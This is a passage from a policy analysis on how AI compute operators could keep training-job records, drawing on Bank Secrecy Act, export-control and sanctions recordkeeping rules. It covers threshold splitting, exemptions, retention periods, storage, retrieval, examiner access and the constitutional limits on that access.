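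A domestic recordkeeping rule could use the export rule's number, but the export rule wouldn't do the same job because it works through licenses for chips that go abroad or change use there. If the operator in Columbus bought its accelerators in the United States and rents them to an American developer, the export rule gives an investigator no records to request.

### Splitting the April run

Suppose drafters are considering three triggers for a full job record: a single job of more than 10^25 FLOP, a customer total of more than 10^25 FLOP at one operator over 12 months, or an allocation of more than 12,000,000 TPP at one time. Tarn's run, at 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, would meet all three. The table shows what happens if Tarn splits the same work.

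| How Tarn divides the work | Single job over 10^25 FLOP? | 12-month total over 10^25 FLOP? | Over 12,000,000 TPP at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 accounts at one operator, each with 500 chips for April | No; 5.2 × 10^23 each | Only if the operator links the accounts | Only if the operator links the accounts; 8 million each |
| One operator, 10,000 chips for 10 days in each of April, May and June | No; 3.5 × 10^24 each | Yes | Yes; 160 million |
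| Four operators, each with 2,500 chips for April | No; 2.6 × 10^24 each | No | Yes; 40 million each |
| 20 operators, each with 500 chips for April | No; 5.2 × 10^23 each | No | No; 8 million each |
| One operator, 700 chips for 429 days | Yes, on day 414 | No; at most 8.8 × 10^24 | No; 11.2 million |

The capacity threshold works well against a developer in a hurry. Tarn can stop and restart the run or divide it among four operators, but each piece still needs enough chips to require a record. A threshold based on a single job's FLOP is the easiest to evade, because Tarn only has to save a checkpoint and call the next stage a new job.

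An operator should be able to detect that the 20 accounts are linked. If Tarn uses them for one training run, the 500-chip groups have to exchange data, and the same company may be paying all the bills. A bank has to add up cash transactions only if it knows they are by or for the same person. That standard would be too lenient for compute. Drafters could require the operator to combine accounts that share an owner, a source of payment or a network of chips.

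The 700-chip run takes 14 months, and few developers would wait that long for a model that competitors could train in one month. The slower run might still suit a company that wanted to avoid attention. Lengthening the 12-month period would catch the run, but it would also catch ordinary customers. A business that used 100 accelerators continuously would reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight years, even if it never ran a large job.

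It would be better to total the compute used for each model than the compute used in a set period. The job record already has a field for linked earlier jobs, so the operator could add up all the stages that contributed to one model, however far apart they were. If the jobs run by the business with 100 accelerators were unrelated, they wouldn't be added together. The combined test would be 12,000,000 TPP at once or 10^25 FLOP across linked jobs.

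Tarn could still split the job among the 20 operators. Running the pieces at the same time would be hard because connections between distant data centers are much slower than those inside one. Researchers have developed training methods in which the chips exchange results less often, so this may become easier. Tarn could also use the operators one after another and carry a checkpoint between them, but with only 500 chips at a time, the run would take 600 days.

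No operator would see more than a twentieth of the work. An investigator could reconstruct the job afterwards, but only from the records the operators kept on customers below the threshold. Ordinary invoices with a verified name might be enough. This is another reason to keep a simple ledger for every customer and a fuller record for large jobs.

Drafters can also make this kind of split harder by setting the record threshold well below the job size that worries regulators. If each operator must keep a record above R FLOP, a developer needs at least W/R operators to perform W FLOP without leaving a record. Tarn needs two operators if R is 10^25 but 11 if R is 10^24, and it has to pass identity checks and negotiate a contract with each one.

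A structuring offense would apply to Tarn even where no single operator could detect the split. Proving it would probably be harder than in banking. Somebody who makes nine cash deposits of $9,500 in two weeks has few innocent explanations, but a developer may well have used four operators because none of them had 10,000 chips available, or trained in ten-day bursts because chips were cheaper then.

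It might be more practical to punish false statements about linked jobs. If Tarn enters "None" in the linked-jobs field on April 1 after loading a checkpoint from March, a prosecutor would have to show that the person who made the entry knew about the March job, but not why Tarn split the run.

### Companies that train on their own chips

The bank rule for transfer records has two exemptions, in section 1020.410(a)(6) of the eCFR. One covers transfers in which the originator and beneficiary are both on a list that includes banks, securities and commodities brokers, mutual funds, some of their subsidiaries, and US federal, state and local governments. If Marsh wires $4,000 in property tax to the city of Cleveland, her bank still keeps a transfer record because only the city is on the list.

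The other exemption covers transfers in which the originator and beneficiary are the same person and use the same bank. If Marsh moves $50,000 from her savings account to her checking account at Bank A, the bank doesn't have to keep a record of the transfer. If she moves it to her own account at Bank C, both banks must keep one.

These exemptions make sense for money. Most of the listed institutions have their own regulators. Marsh still owns her $50,000 after she moves it, and her account statements will show it leaving one account and arriving in the other.

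If the two Bank Secrecy Act exemptions were copied to compute, they could exempt many of the largest jobs. The first would cover jobs that one compute operator runs for another, so a developer with its own data center could rent 50,000 more chips from a cloud company without either of them keeping a job record. The second would cover training jobs in which the operator and the user are the same company, as when Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips.

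Marsh still has the same $50,000 after her transfer, but a developer that runs 10,000 of its own chips for a month has a new model. An exemption for in-house training would also remove the record in the cases where an investigator has the fewest substitutes for it.

Drafters could accidentally create the same gap in how they define an operator. The BSA mostly covers firms that handle money for other people. FinCEN ruled in 2014 that a company mining bitcoin solely for its own purposes was not a money services business. A compute law that covered only companies that "provide" computing to customers would similarly miss in-house clusters. The law could instead cover anyone who controls more than a set amount of capacity, whoever uses it. It should count a parent and its subsidiaries as one company, so that a developer couldn't avoid the law by dividing its chips among subsidiaries.

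There is good reason to let companies use their scheduling logs as records about themselves, since they may object that separate records would merely repeat the logs. This objection doesn't justify exempting them. The number of jobs is a more serious problem. A full record for each of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 880,000 jobs would make the few that matter hard to find. The same thresholds could apply inside a company as outside it, so a small experiment on eight chips would stay in the ordinary log.

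The export rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A similar exemption would be risky in a recordkeeping rule, because a retailer can use the same chips to train a language model the next week. An investigator would then need a record to tell whether the exemption still applied. A short entry listing the chips, the hours and the declared purpose would take the retailer little effort.

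Governments might have a better case for an exemption. A national laboratory that runs a classified simulation on its own supercomputer can't put the details in a file open to examiners without clearance. The laboratory could still keep a record, classified at the same level as the job, and show it only to people with the necessary clearance.

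## How long to keep the records and how to make them findable

Banks must keep their BSA records for five years under section 1010.430(d) in the eCFR. If the Treasury requires extra records through a geographic targeting order, it sets the retention period in the order, up to five years.

Section 1010.430(d) doesn't specify when the five-year retention period starts. For a wire transfer, the natural choice is the day the bank makes the record, so Bank A could delete its record of Marsh's wire five years after March 2. A bank keeps, for five years from the date of the report, a copy of each report filed.

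Section 1020.220 in the eCFR sets two retention periods for identity files. The bank must keep the customer's identifying details until five years after the account closes, and it can discard its verification notes five years after making them. If Marsh opened her account in 2010 and closes it in 2030, Bank A must keep her name and address until 2035, but it could have discarded its description of her driver's license in 2015.

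Counting the retention period from account closure is a good idea, because the customer's details then outlast every transaction record that depends on them. The shorter period for the notes is harder to defend. An investigator who suspects a false name will want to know which documents the bank saw, and for an old account those notes may no longer exist.

### Why five years

The federal government generally has five years to sue to collect a civil penalty, as Judge Bates noted in *United States v. Project on Gov't Oversight*, and five years to prosecute a crime. Once the government can no longer bring a case, a record is less useful to it, but the bank still has to store and protect the record.

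In the U.S. Code's *Retention of records by insured depository institutions*, Congress let the Treasury choose how long banks must keep each type of record. The period can be up to six years, or longer if the Treasury determines that a particular type needs it. A compute law could let its regulator set periods the same way.

Even for banks, the retention period doesn't exactly match the legal time limits. Banks must keep records for five years, but FinCEN can assess a civil penalty for six years after a transaction, so a bank may lawfully delete a record while it can still be fined. Agents who first hear of a wire transfer four and a half years after it was made also have only six months to investigate and request the record before the bank may delete it.

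Export controls deal with this better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Recordkeeping*, part 762 of the export regulations, prohibits a company from destroying a record that an agency has requested unless the agency gives written permission. The ban applies even if the request is informal, and it continues after the normal retention period ends. A compute rule should include the same provision.

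Companies must normally keep export records for five years after the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If a company ships a server in 2026 and knows that the buyer re-exported it in 2029, it must keep the records until 2034.

In April 2024 Congress extended the time limit for civil and criminal cases under two major sanctions laws from five years to ten. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office, then raised the period for keeping sanctions records from five years to ten to match, effective March 12, 2025. The ten years run from the transaction or, if the government froze the property, from the property's release, according to RegAlert's *OFAC Interim Final Rule* (2024).

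OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) describes two objections. One commenter wanted more time to obtain storage, and OFAC replied that companies had already had six months. Another warned that EU anti-money-laundering law requires banks to delete transaction records five years after they stop dealing with a regular customer. OFAC acknowledged the potential conflict but kept the ten-year retention period, adding that its enforcement guidelines take conflicting laws into account.

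### Choosing a period for compute

The easiest rule to copy would be to keep records for five years after a job ends. That would suit offenses that are complete when the job ends, such as renting chips to a barred customer. It suits harm from the resulting model less well, because a developer can use a model, or build new ones from it, long after the training run. Heim and colleagues count tracing responsibility after an incident among the main purposes of compute records, and the records can't serve that purpose if the operator deletes them before the incident happens.

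There is little evidence on how late such harms are discovered. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so even that model is less than five years old.

Drafters could start the retention period when the developer retires the model, much as a bank starts the retention period for identity records when an account closes. But the operator in Columbus, unlike a bank closing an account, wouldn't know when Tarn stopped using its model. And if Tarn had published the model for anyone to download, Tarn couldn't retire it.

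Lawmakers have faced a similar problem with offenses that stay hidden. For customs fraud, the U.S. Code's *Limitation of actions* gives the government five years to sue after discovering the fraud. For certain false claims against the government, the U.S. Code's *Limitations* allows six years from the violation or three years from when officials knew or should have known the facts, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten years from the violation.

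These time limits work for courts, which look back from a discovery that has already happened. But an operator deciding in year five whether to delete a record can't know what somebody will discover in year seven, so it needs a fixed retention period long enough to cover the latest case the law allows.

Keeping records for ten years after the job ends seems reasonable. That matches both the sanctions period and the outer limit for those false claims, and short records take little storage. Old records can still leak, which is the main argument against keeping them this long, but the size and dates of a nine-year-old training run are unlikely to be worth much to a competitor.

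Some jobs have no clear end. A company may answer users' requests from the same cluster for years, so the operator could close that record every December and open a new one linked to it. Links between training jobs can break. If Tarn builds a new model from its April model eight years later, the new job's record will link to one that the operator can delete two years after that. The simplest remedy is to copy the earlier job's number, dates and estimated FLOP into the new record.

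The operator should keep the whole identity file, including the verification notes, until ten years after the customer runs its last job or closes its account, whichever is later. Otherwise the operator might be unable to connect the customer name on a job record to anyone.

European customers may create the conflict that OFAC's commenter described. The money-laundering directive is aimed at financial firms, but the EU's general privacy law applies to cloud companies. Heim and colleagues point out that this law protects individuals and typically puts fewer limits on data about companies. Records of Tarn's name, chips and hours should therefore cause less trouble than records of its owners' birth dates or its engineers' logins. Drafters may have to accept a shorter period for some personal details, even though those details would be most useful when the customer is a shell company.

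### How much storage the records need

A job summary is tiny beside the telemetry, the measurements that a data center takes of its own machines. Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators and takes 50 readings from each one every ten seconds, at eight bytes a reading:

100,000 × 50 × 8 = 40 million bytes every ten seconds, or about 346 gigabytes a day

Over five years, that comes to about 630 terabytes. If the same operator ran a million jobs a year and wrote a two-kilobyte summary of each, five years of summaries would take up 10 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

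Even 630 terabytes of readings might not show whether a job was training, because readings ten seconds apart would miss much of what Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relied on. The classifier used nine readings a second. Storing readings at that rate would take more space, but the operator could keep a random half-minute from each hour and delete the rest.

| What the operator keeps | One year | Five years | Ten years |
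|---|---|---|---|
| A million job summaries a year, 2 kilobytes each | 2 GB | 10 GB | 20 GB |
| 50 readings per chip every ten seconds | 126 TB | 631 TB | 1,261 TB |
| Nine readings per chip every second | 227 TB | 1,135 TB | 2,271 TB |
| A random half-minute per hour of the nine readings | 1.9 TB | 9.5 TB | 19 TB |

These figures are based on eight-byte readings with no compression and no backup copies. Compression would probably shrink the telemetry considerably, since many readings barely change from one moment to the next.

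A sensible rule would set different retention periods for different records. The operator would keep job summaries for ten years and full telemetry until 90 days after the job ends, so that it has time to ask the customer about any mismatch with the declared purpose. At 346 gigabytes a day, 90 days of readings take up about 31 terabytes. Readings from a job still in progress would add to this.

The random sample is small enough to keep for the full ten years. Tarn's April run would leave 720 half-minute samples for each chip, and an investigator could test them years later with a better classifier than the operator had at the time. The operator should pick each half-minute after it has passed, so that a customer can't switch to innocent work whenever a sample is due. A short hidden job could still fall between samples.

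The operator also needs a list of which chips worked on which job, or nobody will be able to match the readings to a customer. A list of 10,000 serial numbers at 20 bytes each takes 200 kilobytes, which is a hundred times the size of Tarn's job summary but still very little.

### Finding a record

All BSA records must be "accessible within a reasonable period of time", allowing for the kind of record and its age. Section 1020.410(a)(4) in the eCFR also requires banks to be able to find transfer records by name. Bank A must be able to find its record of the $5,000 wire by Marsh's name, and also by her account number because she is an established customer with an account she uses for transfers. Bank C must be able to do the same for Harlow. Bank B, the intermediary, has no duty to find the order by either name. FinCEN applied the same retrieval rule to money transmitters.

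The original proposal required banks to be able to access these records "readily", and many commenters asked how quickly they would have to do so. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve agreed that the word was ambiguous and removed it. They explained that a reasonable time depends on how many records an agency requests, how old they are, how much detail the agency supplies, and how well the bank can search. Agents usually give approximate dates, which narrows the search.

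Searching by name works for banks because investigators often start with a suspect. A compute investigator may start with a harmful model, or with a building in Columbus that drew 10 megawatts in April. The export rules are a little closer to what is needed, because they require a company that stores records as digital images to be able to find everything about a transaction from a party's name, a country or a document's reference number.

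A compute operator should be able to search its records by customer name, company identifier, account number, job number, site, date and number of chips. The model's name would also be useful, but developers often choose it after training, so the customer would have to supply it later. Resellers in the middle of a chain should at least be able to search by job number. If Pell had only Bank B's duties, the trail from Columbus to Tarn could stop in Texas.

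### Formats and alterations

A bank need not keep transfer information "in any particular manner" as long as it can retrieve the information. The 1995 rule expressly allowed electronic records after two commenters asked about optical disks. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve also let banks keep an audio recording of a customer's spoken order and store records away from the branch that took the order. This flexibility has proved useful, since a rule written around optical disks would have needed replacing long ago.

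Drafters of compute rules could leave the storage format open too, but they should require operators to be able to produce the records in one common file format. Otherwise, an investigator reconstructing a training run split among 20 operators could receive logs in 20 different formats.

The BSA rules do not require tamper-evident storage, which reveals whether anyone has changed a record. Compute operators need it more than banks do, because a job record often has no second copy to check it against.

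The export rules require a company that keeps copies instead of originals to preserve the first image and log every later change, who made it and when. The company must store that history so that nobody can alter it. But these requirements don't apply to original records kept in the form in which the company created them. A scheduling log is an original, so drafters who copied the export rule word for word would leave it unprotected.

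A hash would provide some protection against later changes to the records. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. The operator could calculate one hash from each day's new and amended records and send it to an outside body, which would learn nothing about the jobs. At 32 bytes a day, the hashes would take up about 12 kilobytes a year. If the operator later changed Tarn's stop date from April 30 to April 20, the altered file would no longer match its hash. Operators could still correct honest mistakes by adding a dated entry. The outside body couldn't use a hash to detect an entry that was false from the start.

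### How records get lost

An operator may go out of business before the ten years are up. When a US bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can take over its records as receiver and keep them on a set schedule. The FDIC's *Record Retention Requirements* explains that in 2014 the agency proposed similar schedules for other failed financial companies. Compute operators have no such receiver. If Sorrel closed, whoever sold off its assets would have little reason to pay to store its old customer files.

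Because job summaries are small, each operator could leave an encrypted copy with an independent custodian and name that custodian when it registers. The custodian would also have to keep the decryption key for ten years, since the copy can't be read without it.

Records can also be lost, less visibly, when an operator is sold. A buyer may want the operator's chips and buildings but not its old billing system, or may move only current customers to its own system. The rule should make the seller responsible for the records until the buyer accepts them in writing.

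Identifiers also change. Tarn Labs might rename itself, or a new billing system might give it a different account number. A search for the new name or number would then miss the record of the April run. Operators should keep a dated list of each customer's names and account numbers, and never reuse a job number. The Legal Entity Identifier helps because a company keeps the same code when it changes its name.

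An operator can keep every record and still be unable to find the right one. In the online forum thread *re bsa wire transfer retrievability*, a BSA auditor described wire records filed only by month and day and asked how other institutions met the requirement to find them by name. A bank that handles 40 such wires on each of 250 working days a year will have 50,000 records after five years. If Marsh has an account, the bank can look up the date on her statement and then check that day's 40 orders. The BSA rule allows a bank to find a transfer record through another record in this way. If the sender has no account, somebody might have to read all 50,000.

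Raw scheduling logs could be worse, because they may identify a job only by a project code and the username of an engineer who may have left years ago.

### Testing retrieval

The way to find these failures before an investigation is to request some records and check what comes back. Bank examiners already sample transfers, and FFIEC procedures call for checking some international payment messages for missing or meaningless party details. The FDIC's *DOS Manual of Examination Policies* (1995) suggested that a short sampling period might be enough at a large bank, which has many transactions, while a small bank might need a longer one.

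Checking records from a short recent period is a good way to test whether staff fill in the fields, but it shows little about whether records survive, because last month's files haven't yet been through a sale of the business, a change of software or a customer's change of name. A compute examiner should deliberately include old jobs, closed accounts, renamed customers and jobs that came through resellers.

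Some requests should start from evidence outside the operator's index, since a sample drawn from the index can't include a record missing from it. The examiner might give the operator only the date and amount of a $14.4 million payment, or the month a building's electricity use jumped. The operator would have to find the job, the customer's identity file, the invoice and the telemetry sample. The examiner would time each step and check the files against their hashes.

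The examiner does not need to request many records. If 5 percent of an operator's records cannot be retrieved, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954). Very large jobs are rare enough that the examiner could ask for the records of all of them.

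## How examiners and investigators get to see the records

A bank holds its own BSA records, so the government has to ask for them. An examiner checking whether Bank A keeps proper transfer records can look through them without suspecting anybody, but an investigator who wants to know whom Ellen Marsh paid will normally need a subpoena. The duty to keep a record doesn't by itself give investigators a right to read it, and section 1010.920 of the BSA rules leaves other laws to govern most access.

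### The routes to a bank's records

Bank supervisors and the IRS, which conduct examinations for FinCEN, have the broadest access to records. Section 1010.810(f), in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), lets them examine "any books, papers, records, or other data" relevant to the recordkeeping or reporting rules.

| Route | Who uses it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Agencies with authority from FinCEN | No suspicion |
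| Treasury summons | Senior Treasury and IRS officials | A civil inquiry into BSA compliance |
| 120-hour request | Federal banking agencies | A question about money-laundering compliance by a bank or its customer |
| Section 314(a) request | Law enforcement agencies, through FinCEN | Reasonable suspicion of money laundering or terrorism |
| Grand jury subpoena | Prosecutors | Relevance to a criminal investigation |
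| Search warrant | Police and federal agents | A judge's finding of probable cause |

The IRS's *Special Procedures* (2025) describes how a Treasury summons can be used when a business refuses to cooperate with an examiner. The examiner first tries to get the records voluntarily. If that fails, a territory manager, two levels above the examiner, can sign a summons for records or testimony. If the business still refuses, the IRS has to ask a federal prosecutor to take the matter to court, and a business that disobeys the court's order can be held in contempt. The IRS can't issue a summons once it has referred the case for criminal prosecution.

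The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added the 120-hour rule, which is in section 5318(k) of title 31. When a federal banking agency asks, a bank has that long to produce the documents on any account it manages in the United States. The same section covers foreign banks that hold accounts at US banks. If a foreign bank defies a US summons or subpoena for its records, the Treasury or the Justice Department can order the US bank to close the account. A compute law could similarly let officials order the operator in Columbus to stop supplying a foreign reseller such as Sorrel.

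Section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act helps when investigators have a suspect but don't know which bank to ask. FinCEN sends the name to thousands of institutions, and each one searches its current accounts, accounts from the past 12 months and transactions from the past six. An institution that finds a match reports it to FinCEN, usually within two weeks. The investigators then need a subpoena or other legal process to get the documents.

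A similar request could help reconstruct a training run that Tarn had split among 20 operators. No operator would know about the others, but an investigator could ask all of them whether Tarn was a customer. The six-month limit on transactions would be too short, because Tarn could use the operators one after another for 600 days. The search would also miss a shell company such as Larch Analytics unless the investigator already had its name.

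### How an examination works

The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act Examiner Responsibilities* (2026) gives examiners detailed guidance. Suppose the IRS selects Quill Remit, an invented money transmitter with three Ohio branches, for examination.

The examiner starts by reading the reports Quill has filed with FinCEN and the files from any earlier examination, but is not allowed to look at Quill's tax records. The examiner then mails Quill an appointment letter and a list of the records to have ready. Quill gets about 30 days to prepare.

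At Quill's office, the examiner interviews the compliance officer and the clerks who handle transfers, then asks for a demonstration. If Quill requires identification for transfers of $1,000 or more, the examiner has someone enter a test transfer of $1,500 to see whether the system blocks it until the clerk fills in the identification details. This can reveal a weakness that a sample of old records might miss.

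The examination usually covers the latest six months, and the examiner begins with the latest three. For a very large transmitter, one month may be enough. The examiner sorts Quill's electronic file to find transfers that required a record and any that look like splitting, rather than checking every transfer. At a headquarters, the examiner analyzes all the branches' records together, since a customer may have used several branches to stay below a threshold. For the largest firms, the IRS suggests combining a statistical sample with a check of every transaction above a chosen size.

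According to the FFIEC, bank examiners similarly use the bank's own risk assessment and earlier audit results to choose a sample of higher-risk transfers. They may also get an electronic list of accounts and sort it to find those with too little information.

The examiner and Quill discuss problems as they come up. The examiner then lists any violations in a letter and recommends how to fix them. The examiner can cite Quill for breaking the law or the regulations, but not for ignoring FinCEN's guidance. The examiner also can't blame a business for missing a pattern it couldn't have found in its own data. Compute operators would need the same protection, because an operator that rented 500 chips to Tarn couldn't have known about the other 9,500.

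For serious violations, the examiner prepares a referral to FinCEN that includes a compliance ratio for each requirement. In an example from the IRS, a business made 46 of the 56 required records of money order sales, a ratio of 82 percent. FinCEN usually closes the case, sends a warning letter or imposes a civil penalty. Examiners don't normally refer isolated first offenses, but false entries, altered records and repeated failures can lead to a referral.

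The main civil penalty for recordkeeping failures requires a willful violation, which includes recklessness and deliberately avoiding learning about the rules. FinCEN can also penalize directors, officers and employees who willfully take part. Criminal penalties can be much heavier. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allowed up to ten years in prison for some violations that formed part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

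The same page has a penalty for false statements, but it covers only statements in a required report. If drafters copied that wording, the penalty would not cover a false entry in a job record's linked-jobs field, so they should extend it to records.

A compute agency would also have less information for choosing whom to examine. In late 2025, FinCEN reviewed more than a million currency transaction reports and 87,000 suspicious activity reports from businesses near the Mexican border. That led to six notices of investigation and dozens of referrals to the IRS, according to *FinCEN Investigating 6 Border MSBs*. An agency that received no reports from compute operators would have to choose from the register of operators instead, perhaps starting with those that had the most chips or whose electricity use didn't match their declared capacity.

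### Changes to bank supervision in 2026

FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to take a larger part in bank supervision. Under the plan, a federal bank supervisor would have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' written notice before taking significant action over a bank's anti-money-laundering program, except in urgent cases. Supervisors have never had to consult FinCEN on such actions, according to its summary of the plan (FinCEN, 2026). If the bank had set up its program properly, agencies would generally act only on a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out, according to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

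FinCEN would see the examiners' working papers and could comment, but it couldn't veto an action. The law firm Davis Polk's *Proposed AML/CFT program rules provide new framework for AML/CFT supervision and enforcement* (2026) questions whether FinCEN has enough people for the job, since it had about 225 employees in January 2026 and no bank examiners. Davis Polk also doubts that the new standard differs much from current practice. The Federal Reserve published its own version in July, which omits the duty to consult FinCEN. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' rules as proposals.

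In a separate change, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has, since February 2026, given its examiners more freedom to rely on a bank's own independent testing and to limit the transactions they check themselves. The OCC's *Community Bank Minimum Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Examination Procedures* (2025) sets out the change, which applies to national banks and federal savings associations with up to $30 billion in assets.

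The focus on systemic failures makes sense for a bank that handles millions of payments, because an examiner can learn little about the whole from a few bad records. It would work poorly for compute, because an operator may run only a handful of very large jobs in a year, and a single missing record could be the one an investigator needs.

### Why the courts allowed the bank rules

Bankers, a customer and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the BSA soon after it passed. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the recordkeeping rules. It held that making a bank keep a record was not a search or seizure under the Fourth Amendment, because the government still needed legal process to see the record. The Court also upheld the rules on reporting large cash transactions, though two justices in the majority warned that extending the reporting rules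 significantly could raise serious constitutional questions.

*Shultz* left open what rights a customer has when the government asks for the records. The Court answered that question two years later in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents investigating Mitch Miller over an illegal whiskey distillery had used grand jury subpoenas to get his checks, deposit slips and statements from two banks, neither of which told him. The Court held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records, because they belonged to the banks and he had voluntarily given the banks the information in them. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

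Congress gave customers some of that protection back in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. If the IRS served a summons on Bank A for Marsh's records, it would have to send Marsh a copy and explain how to challenge it. She would have 10 days to go to court, or 14 if the notice came by mail. The IRS says its examiner must leave the package unopened if the records arrive before that time runs out. A judge can delay the notice by up to 90 days if telling the customer would jeopardize the investigation.

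The Act has large gaps. It protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so if Harlow Tools is a corporation, it would get no notice. It doesn't generally cover money transmitters, so Marsh would lose her right to notice if she used one instead of her bank. It also exempts ordinary bank examinations and most grand jury subpoenas.

Almost every customer with a large compute job is a company, so a compute law that copied the Act word for word would give a customer like Tarn no notice and no chance to object.

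### Three tests for compute records

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerns the rights of the business that keeps the records. Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records, and it remained in force.

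The Court allows weaker protection in "closely regulated" industries, but it said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. A government lawyer might argue that AI computing should be the fifth because of its dangers, but drafting a law that depended on winning that argument would be unwise, since compute operators have no long history of inspection.

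The Treasury summons is a safer model because a business can refuse and make its case in court before facing any penalty for refusing. An operator could use the delay to alter or delete its records, but daily hashes and a ban on destroying requested records would guard against that.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerns the customer's rights. While investigating a series of store robberies, the FBI obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, which gave 12,898 location points. The Court held, again by five to four, that the government generally needs a warrant for this kind of data. It reasoned that the records revealed nearly everywhere Carpenter had been, and that he could hardly have avoided creating them without giving up his phone. The Court described its decision as narrow and did not overrule *Miller*.

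Tarn's job record looks more like Miller's bank statements. It shows that a company rented 10,000 chips in Columbus for a month and reveals almost nothing about anybody's private life. The login records are a harder case, because a month of times and IP addresses can show when each engineer worked and sometimes roughly where. In the first few years after *Carpenter*, federal appeals courts mostly declined to extend it to IP addresses. Drafters could still require operators to keep the logins in a separate file that can be opened only with a court order, which would hinder an examiner little.

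The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is a more immediate obstacle than either case. It restricts what companies offering "remote computing service", which means computer storage or processing for the public, may tell the government about their customers. Cloud operators probably fall under this definition. On a plain reading, the Act would divide Tarn's file like this:

| Information | What the government needs |
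|---|---|
| Name, address, length of service, session times, IP addresses and source of payment | A subpoena |
| Number of chips, site, estimated FLOP, declared purpose and linked jobs | Probably a court order |
| Code, training data and the model itself | In practice, a warrant |

To get the court order, the government must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. A routine examiner has no criminal investigation and often no suspicion. The examiner could perhaps subpoena the customer's name, but not the main fields of the job record.

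An agency can't remove this obstacle by regulation, because the restriction is in a statute. Congress would have to write an exception for examiners, ideally one that lists the fields they may see. Alternatively, operators could have customers agree to examination in their contracts, since the Act allows disclosure with consent. But relying on that consent would be awkward if the law forced every operator to demand it.

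The Act restricts what a provider reveals about its customers, so it shouldn't prevent an examiner from seeing a company's records of its own training runs. It also may not cover a data center built for a single tenant, because its operator arguably isn't serving the public. In this respect, in-house compute would be easier to examine than rented compute.

### Whether job records deserve the same treatment

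There is a good case for treating the basic job record like a bank record, because the operator creates most of it for billing, the customer knows this, and the customer is usually a company. Other industries have similar duties. Heim and colleagues cite airlines, which keep passenger records and check identities. They also noted in 2024 that neither the US executive order on AI nor the EU's AI Act had developed practical means for robust spot checks. Without such checks, a regulator has to trust what companies choose to disclose.

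The strongest objection is that the records could reveal trade secrets. A record of Marsh's $5,000 wire would be useless to almost anyone else, but a rival who learned that Tarn had used 10,000 chips for 30 days could estimate the size of Tarn's next model and perhaps its release date. Hiding Tarn's name might not help, because few companies run jobs that large. There is also a political risk, because officials who can see which companies are training large models could use that information to pressure a company they dislike or favor one they prefer.

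Another objection is that the declared purpose and the links to earlier jobs would exist largely because the law required them. *Miller* depended partly on customers having given their information to the bank voluntarily, and Tarn could argue that it had no choice about providing these two fields.

These objections seem to justify limits on who sees the records and why, more than an exemption from examination. The limits should probably be stricter than those for banks, at least during a training run, when knowing its size could help a competitor most.

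### What a compute examiner would need

The law would first have to name a responsible agency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is an obvious candidate because it already deals with advanced chips and has rules for inspecting export records. Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the same department. Whichever agency the law named would have to hire its own examiners.

Some examiners must be able to read a scheduling log and judge whether a utilization figure is plausible. The IRS offers a useful precedent: when its examiners examine a headquarters, they consider asking computer audit specialists for help. A compute agency could likewise pair ordinary examiners, who can check names, invoices and dates, with a smaller group of engineers. It would have to compete with AI companies to hire those engineers.

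The IRS sampling method needs some changes because its examiners usually start with three months of records, which could easily miss an operator's only very large job. A compute examiner could cover a full year, checking all the very large jobs and a random sample of the others. The test transaction would carry over well. The examiner could have the operator's staff enter an order for 800 accelerators with the purpose left blank, and see whether the system releases the machines.

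The compliance ratio should count accelerator-hours as well as records. Suppose an operator ran Tarn's job, which used 7.2 million accelerator-hours, and 99 others that used 50,000 each, and kept proper records of all except Tarn's. Its ratio would be 99 percent by number of jobs but 41 percent by accelerator-hours, because the 99 smaller jobs add up to 4.95 million hours.

To protect trade secrets, examiners should work at the operator's premises, as IRS examiners generally do, and take away notes on problems instead of copies of the files. Examiners wouldn't need Tarn's code, data or model to check a job record. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority can already go to prison for up to a year. It would also help to require a waiting period before examiners could work for an AI company.

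Two BSA rules are also worth adopting. Treasury staff generally can't pass summoned material to other departments, except to the Justice Department for a possible violation of federal law. According to the IRS, a federal court in *United States v. Deak-Perera & Co.* (1983) barred examiners from using a BSA examination as cover for a tax examination. A compute law could explicitly bar examiners from collecting information for tax, antitrust or government purchasing purposes.

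### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Their agreement follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

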